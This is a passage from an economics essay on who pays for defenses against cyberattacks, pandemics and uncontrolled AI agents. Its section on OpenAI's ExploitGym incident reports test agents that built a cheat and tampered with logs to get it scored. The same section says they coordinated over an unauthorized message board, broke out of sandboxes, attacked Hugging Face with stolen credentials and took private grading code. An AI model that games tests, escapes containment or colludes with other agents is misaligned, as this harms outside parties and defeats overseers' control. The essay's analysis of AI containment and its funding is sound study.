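Regulation can require the safeguard regardless of what the company is worth. Shavell lists it as a remedy, along with criminal penalties and liability for related parties such as parent companies. Regulation is limited by the regulator's knowledge of which precautions are worthwhile, and it doesn't make a company that follows the rules pay for the remaining harm. Making software vendors liable for flaws would give them more reason to protect customers such as hospitals, but vendors can't pay more than they own either.

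These pressures are weak for water utilities. Residents can't switch to another supplier, and they rarely know how secure theirs is. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October. The associations' members would have had to pay for the improvements, so the theory would predict their opposition, although they also argued that state inspectors lacked the expertise.

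Health care is more regulated and has some very large companies, but that didn't prevent its most damaging cyberattack. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical payments, through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. The attack delayed payments to hospitals across the country and exposed the records of about 190 million people. UnitedHealth estimated its own cost that year at about $3 billion. The company had enough money, legal duties and a reputation to protect, but it still missed an inexpensive precaution. One failure doesn't show that these pressures have no effect, since prevented attacks rarely make the news.

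New York combined rules with money. In 2024 it required hospitals to adopt cybersecurity programs, and it had already set aside $500 million to help health care facilities upgrade their technology. Without funding, a struggling hospital might have had to choose between paying for security and paying nurses.

### How much the largest risks could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated what society should be willing to pay to avoid extinction caused by AI. His model balances what people give up today against their chance of surviving to enjoy the future:

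s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises 1 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

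The full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. Its baseline assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

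| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Better tools can justify spending less, as in the Gordon–Loeb model. The optimal amount of spending can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline yields about $3 of benefit. If the risk were 0.1 percent, that dollar would yield about 30 cents and wouldn't be worth spending.

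Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. The best level was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that society should spend nothing. Raising the maximum risk to 10 percent increases the average to 20.7 percent of GDP.

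The model provides a benchmark for total spending, but it doesn't measure the present shortfall. Measuring the shortfall would require a count of what governments, companies and donors already spend on these risks, and evidence of what another dollar would achieve. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now," and put it at at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is more than Gartner expects the world to spend on computer security in 2026, and very little of Gartner's total is meant to prevent extinction. So a large gap is likely if Jones's assumptions are roughly right. But the value of another dollar depends mostly on how effective the spending is, and estimates of that are largely guesses.

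The model also treats the population as one person deciding for everyone. In a reply, *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones doesn't say who would pay. A country that developed COVID vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that contributed nothing.

Chevalier uses asteroid defense to test how governments behave in such cases. The United States spent roughly $3 billion, on a generous estimate, on a program that may have cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. The estimate is rough, and the program may have done better than planned. But asteroid defense is popular, with only 9 percent of Americans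 in a 2023 survey thinking NASA shouldn't do it. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

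## Who pays for defense against pandemics and misbehaving AI systems

Nobody sells private protection from an asteroid, but people can buy some protection from a pandemic, such as a mask or a dose of vaccine, and companies can buy tools that control their own AI agents. Most of the people a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would harm, however, aren't customers of anyone who could prevent that harm.

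Early detection, checks on DNA orders, cleaner indoor air and fast vaccine development would all make a pandemic less dangerous. Private demand is much stronger for some of them than for others.

### Finding an outbreak early

If infections double every three days, a system that finds a new virus 12 days sooner finds it when one-sixteenth as many people have it. Health agencies everywhere can act on the warning, so it is close to a pure public good. A hospital that paid for the testing would keep very little of the benefit. A country can even be worse off for giving the warning. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID in November 2021, other governments banned flights from there within days.

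Governments are the main buyers of defense against pandemics and misbehaving AI systems. In October 2026 the British government announced a nonprofit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million between them.

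The companies are contributing computing, credits for using their models, access to restricted models and technical support, but no cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Credits can pay for a model to search millions of genetic sequences for one that looks new, but somebody still has to collect the samples and pay a laboratory to sequence them. The government did not say how long its own £100 million has to last. Spread over two years, it would give the lab £50 million a year, but over ten years only £10 million. The lab had no named director, site or start date when the government announced it, so its budget is better evidence of intentions than of protection in 2026.

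### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and a few of those orders could help someone build a dangerous virus. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite a Canadian team that recreated an extinct poxvirus for about $100,000 with DNA ordered by mail. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Many large ones already do this voluntarily.

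Honest customers gain nothing from checks on their own orders, so they have little reason to pay for them. If a maker receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 percent of them, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour on each flagged order, the reviews cost $100,000 a year in staff time. A rival that skips them can charge less and deliver faster. This is a weakest-link defense, because an attacker needs only one careless maker.

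Large buyers could change that cheaply. If drug companies and the agencies that fund research refused to buy from makers that don't screen, a careless maker would lose far more than $100,000.

AI makes the checks harder, because a model might redesign a dangerous protein so that it works the same way but no longer resembles anything on the list. AI developers have paid for a little research on this problem through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a grant to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect proteins that mimic biological threats. But the 11 projects, which cover several subjects, shared just over $5 million, an average of about half a million dollars each.

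### Cleaner indoor air

Of these defenses, cleaner air is the one that private buyers have the most everyday reason to pay for, because it also prevents colds and flu. Suppose an office with 100 employees can install filters that cost $20,000 a year and prevent 100 sick days a year. If each sick day costs the employer $300, the filters save $30,000 a year, so the employer would buy them even without considering pandemics.

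A bar with five employees, by contrast, might spend $5,000 a year on filters and save only $1,500 by preventing five sick days. Its customers might avoid $10,000 worth of illness, but they won't pay more for their drinks because they can't see whether the air is clean. A certificate or an air sensor on the wall might persuade them, so this gap may be easier to close than the one for early detection.

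Even an office that buys air filters will probably choose ones suited to an ordinary flu season, because it gains little from extra capacity needed only in a pandemic. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has named indoor air cleaning as one of the technologies it wants to strengthen (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*), but it hasn't said how much it would spend. Air filter sales would be a poor substitute for that figure, since most buyers want filters for dust, pollen or smoke.

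### Vaccines for outbreaks that haven't happened

Demand for a vaccine is enormous once a pandemic begins and very weak before then. Suppose a company could spend $200 million now to prepare a vaccine against a virus that has a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic. If the pandemic came, the company would earn $2 billion and the vaccine would save society $100 billion. The company would earn only $100 million on average, so it doesn't prepare the vaccine, although the expected benefit to society is $5 billion. A government could get the vaccine prepared by paying slightly more than $100 million of the cost.

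AI can speed up vaccine design, but design may not be the slow step. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing it and getting US authorization took another 11 months. To be faster next time, companies need factories, trial plans and experience with the technology before the outbreak starts, and AI credits don't pay for those.

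The US government had been buying some of that preparation, but it withdrew much of its support in 2025. In May it revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. mRNA vaccines give the body instructions for making a fragment of a virus so the immune system learns to recognize it, and developers can adapt them to a new virus quickly.

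In August the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) mentions contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, as well as proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur that the department rejected or canceled before making an award, so the $500 million is not a cut in one year's spending. The department said mRNA vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID and flu. In Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*, scientists said the department's concerns about safety and effectiveness were factually wrong.

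The department let some final-stage projects finish but said it would start no new ones (ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025)). A federal court has since blocked attempts by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, to change US vaccine policy, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. That doesn't by itself restore canceled development contracts.

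The government had agreed to pay for a public good and then changed its mind about the technology, so free riding doesn't explain these cancellations. The episode bears out Demsetz's warning against assuming that a government will do what the market doesn't.

Private companies didn't make up for the federal cuts. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks* notes that private spending on biodefense slowed at the same time. One would expect this if the government is the main customer, because companies have less reason to invest when their main customer cuts spending.

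### Two start-ups that OpenAI backed

One of the best-known private investments in this field is very small by comparison. Valthos, a New York company, builds AI systems that identify what a biological sequence does and help researchers update medicines to match. It raised a total of $30 million in October 2025 from the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*.

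A month later OpenAI led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio (The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025)). The company works with leading AI developers to identify biological threats that AI could make possible, and tries to develop treatments for them in advance. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, describes it as a spin-out from the biotechnology company HelixNano.

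The database entries VCBacked's *Valthos* (2025) and *Red Queen Bio* (2025) show both companies still at the seed stage in June 2026, with no new funding on record. Seven or eight months without a new round is normal for a start-up, and databases can miss private deals, so this isn't a sign that either is failing. But the $45 million they raised together is about a tenth of the value of the mRNA projects the government wound down in August 2025.

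Red Queen Bio's work with AI developers suggests that they could be a source of private demand that earlier biodefense companies lacked. If someone used a developer's model to make a biological weapon, the developer could face lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation, so it has a reason to pay for defenses that help everybody. OpenAI has also offered a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted biodefense developers and US government partners since May 2026 (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). AI developers' motive is limited, though, because each will care most about attacks that investigators could trace to its own model.

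### An agent's owner and everyone else

A company that uses an AI agent has good reasons to buy tools that stop it from deleting files or leaking customer records, and Gartner's figures show that these tools sell well. If the agent instead breaks into someone else's server, the company may lose nothing and may not even find out, so it will pay less to prevent that.

Some security products protect outsiders as well as the buyer. A gateway that limits which systems an agent can reach, for example, protects strangers' databases as well as its owner's. Underinvestment is a greater problem with agents that a developer is still training or testing, because no customer has bought them yet, and the people they could harm have no say in how securely the developer contains them.

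### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it away from other systems. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible for what followed was an internal research prototype it never planned to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, partly by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

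About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). Zhang and Colby describe how the agents exploited vulnerabilities and used stolen credentials to get into the live systems that Hugging Face's users depend on.

Zhang and Colby write that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but the independent investigators found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). So guarding the answers better probably would not have been enough.

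Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based these findings on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They focused on July 7 to 13. OpenAI reported that on July 19, five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code.

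### Who paid for the break-in

Hugging Face was not a customer or a participant in the test. It could have bought stronger defenses for its own systems, but not a better sandbox for OpenAI. In principle, the two companies could have agreed that OpenAI would contain its agents more securely, but nobody knew in advance which company the agents would attack, and OpenAI could hardly have negotiated with every organization on the internet.

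METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved but not what the attack cost Hugging Face. Without that figure, nobody can compare the harm with what better containment would have cost.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, could move some of the cost back to the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The limits on liability matter little for an incident of this size, because OpenAI, which a 2025 deal valued at $500 billion, could pay for the harm many times over. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent similar break-ins.

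The break-in probably also increased demand for security products, though the evidence is indirect. Zhang and Colby open their account of rising budgets with it and link growing security needs to this year's rise in the market value of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The security chiefs they surveyed mainly attributed higher spending to AI-enabled threats and their companies' own use of AI. Those answers are consistent with an effect from the break-in, but the published results don't separate its effect from that of other attacks or companies' growing use of agents. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check its findings, so at least one vendor gained business directly.

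Suppose a developer could prevent an attack like this by spending $50 million on containment but doesn't. After the attack, 10,000 other companies each spend $20,000 more on security. Vendors can point to the $200 million rise in sales as strong demand, but in this case the boom is one of the costs of underinvestment, because society has spent four times as much as it needed to and the agents remain poorly contained.

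The extra tools would still help against other attackers, so the $200 million wouldn't all be wasted. But researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they're right, developers also have to change how the agents behave, which potential victims can't buy for themselves.

### What developers spend on safety

Developers do bear some of the cost of protecting outsiders. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

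OpenAI has stopped work too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

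Both companies are acting at least partly out of self-interest. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own computers as well as Hugging Face's, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them more reason to avoid a scandal. Their motive matters little to outsiders if the containment works, but it matters more for predicting what the companies will do when a safeguard helps only outsiders.

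If a new model would add $5 billion a year to a developer's profits, delaying its release by six weeks for safety reasons would cost about $580 million. Market forecasts for security products don't include such costs, so sales figures understate what private companies spend on safety.

How much a delay hurts the developer may have little to do with how much it helps everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's six-week delay in December 2026 and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals are continuing theirs. When several developers are close together, the date a dangerous capability first appears depends mainly on the fastest of them, so a pause by any other may not change it.

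The 2-to-3-day estimate leaves out some possible benefits of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model safer, outsiders benefit for as long as people use that model. But the estimate is good evidence that one company can't give society much extra time to prepare, even at great expense. Several developers that stopped together could give society more time, and each would lose less ground to its competitors. However, each would also gain by resuming early.

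### How the amounts compare

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest published plans for funding resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the Foundation's work on resilience, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The money covers biological threats, computer security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of it pays for defense against catastrophe. On October 1 the Foundation's homepage still linked to Zaremba's post as its latest news on resilience and didn't list the grants.

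Zaremba reasons much like the people who worry about underinvestment. Large companies can spend heavily to secure their own systems, so the Foundation plans to concentrate on important organizations with fewer resources. The Foundation gave a similar reason for a separate program of more than $125 million for public health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them.

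| Source of money | Amount | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buying tools that secure AI systems, 2026 | $2.8 billion | Forecast of sales |
| OpenAI's help for operators of essential services | $1 billion | Pledge of subsidized tools, training and support |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Over $130 million | Grants that the Foundation was still finalizing |
| Nvidia's support for AI safety research in Britain | $250 million | Pledge of computing power |
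| British government, for its AI Security Institute | £120 million | Budget plan |
| British government, for the AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Pledge with no timetable |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for the AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million | Pledge of credits, computing, access and support |
| Investors in Valthos and Red Queen Bio | $45 million | Investment that the companies raised in 2025 |
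| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | Grants to 11 projects |
| AI developers' own safety and containment work | Missing | No comparable total |
| DNA screening and cleaner air for pandemic defense | Missing | No comparable total |

Customers will spend about 22 times as much on securing AI systems in 2026 as the OpenAI Foundation was preparing to give in resilience grants. That ratio supports the worry about underinvestment, but it depends on which funding is counted. OpenAI's $1 billion for water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits is by itself more than a third of what customers will spend.

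This offer partly helps operators with little to spend, because it includes training and technical support as well as software. But as with Anthropic's credits, the tools will probably cost OpenAI less to provide than their stated value, and a utility with nobody to install them may never use its share. The number of flaws these organizations repair would measure the program better than the value of the access they receive.

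The Foundation's larger promises are even harder to compare with annual sales. Its $25 billion pledge also covers curing diseases, and OpenAI hadn't said how quickly it would distribute the money when the Associated Press (2025) reported on the pledge. Zaremba has since written that the Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programs within a year and the $25 billion "in the years ahead." If half of the $25 billion goes to resilience over ten years, the Foundation would spend $1.25 billion a year on it, or 44 percent of what customers will spend on securing AI in 2026. If a fifth goes to resilience over 25 years, the Foundation would spend $200 million a year, or 7 percent.

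Other donors give much less, and some of their money goes to measuring the danger. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million for research on whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what people can do in a real laboratory (UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). The results could be worth far more than they cost, even though they don't stop attacks themselves, because estimates of how much to spend on defense depend heavily on the size of the risk.

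Developers' own spending could change the comparison more than any donation could. If the six-week delay in the earlier example cost $580 million, that alone would be more than four times the Foundation's first resilience grants. Without figures from the developers, nobody can say whether spending to protect outsiders from AI systems exceeds commercial sales of AI security tools.

Private demand for AI indirectly pays for much of this work. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the company's success makes the Foundation richer. This also makes the funding unreliable, because a disaster involving OpenAI's models could wipe out much of the Foundation's wealth just when society most needed its grants.
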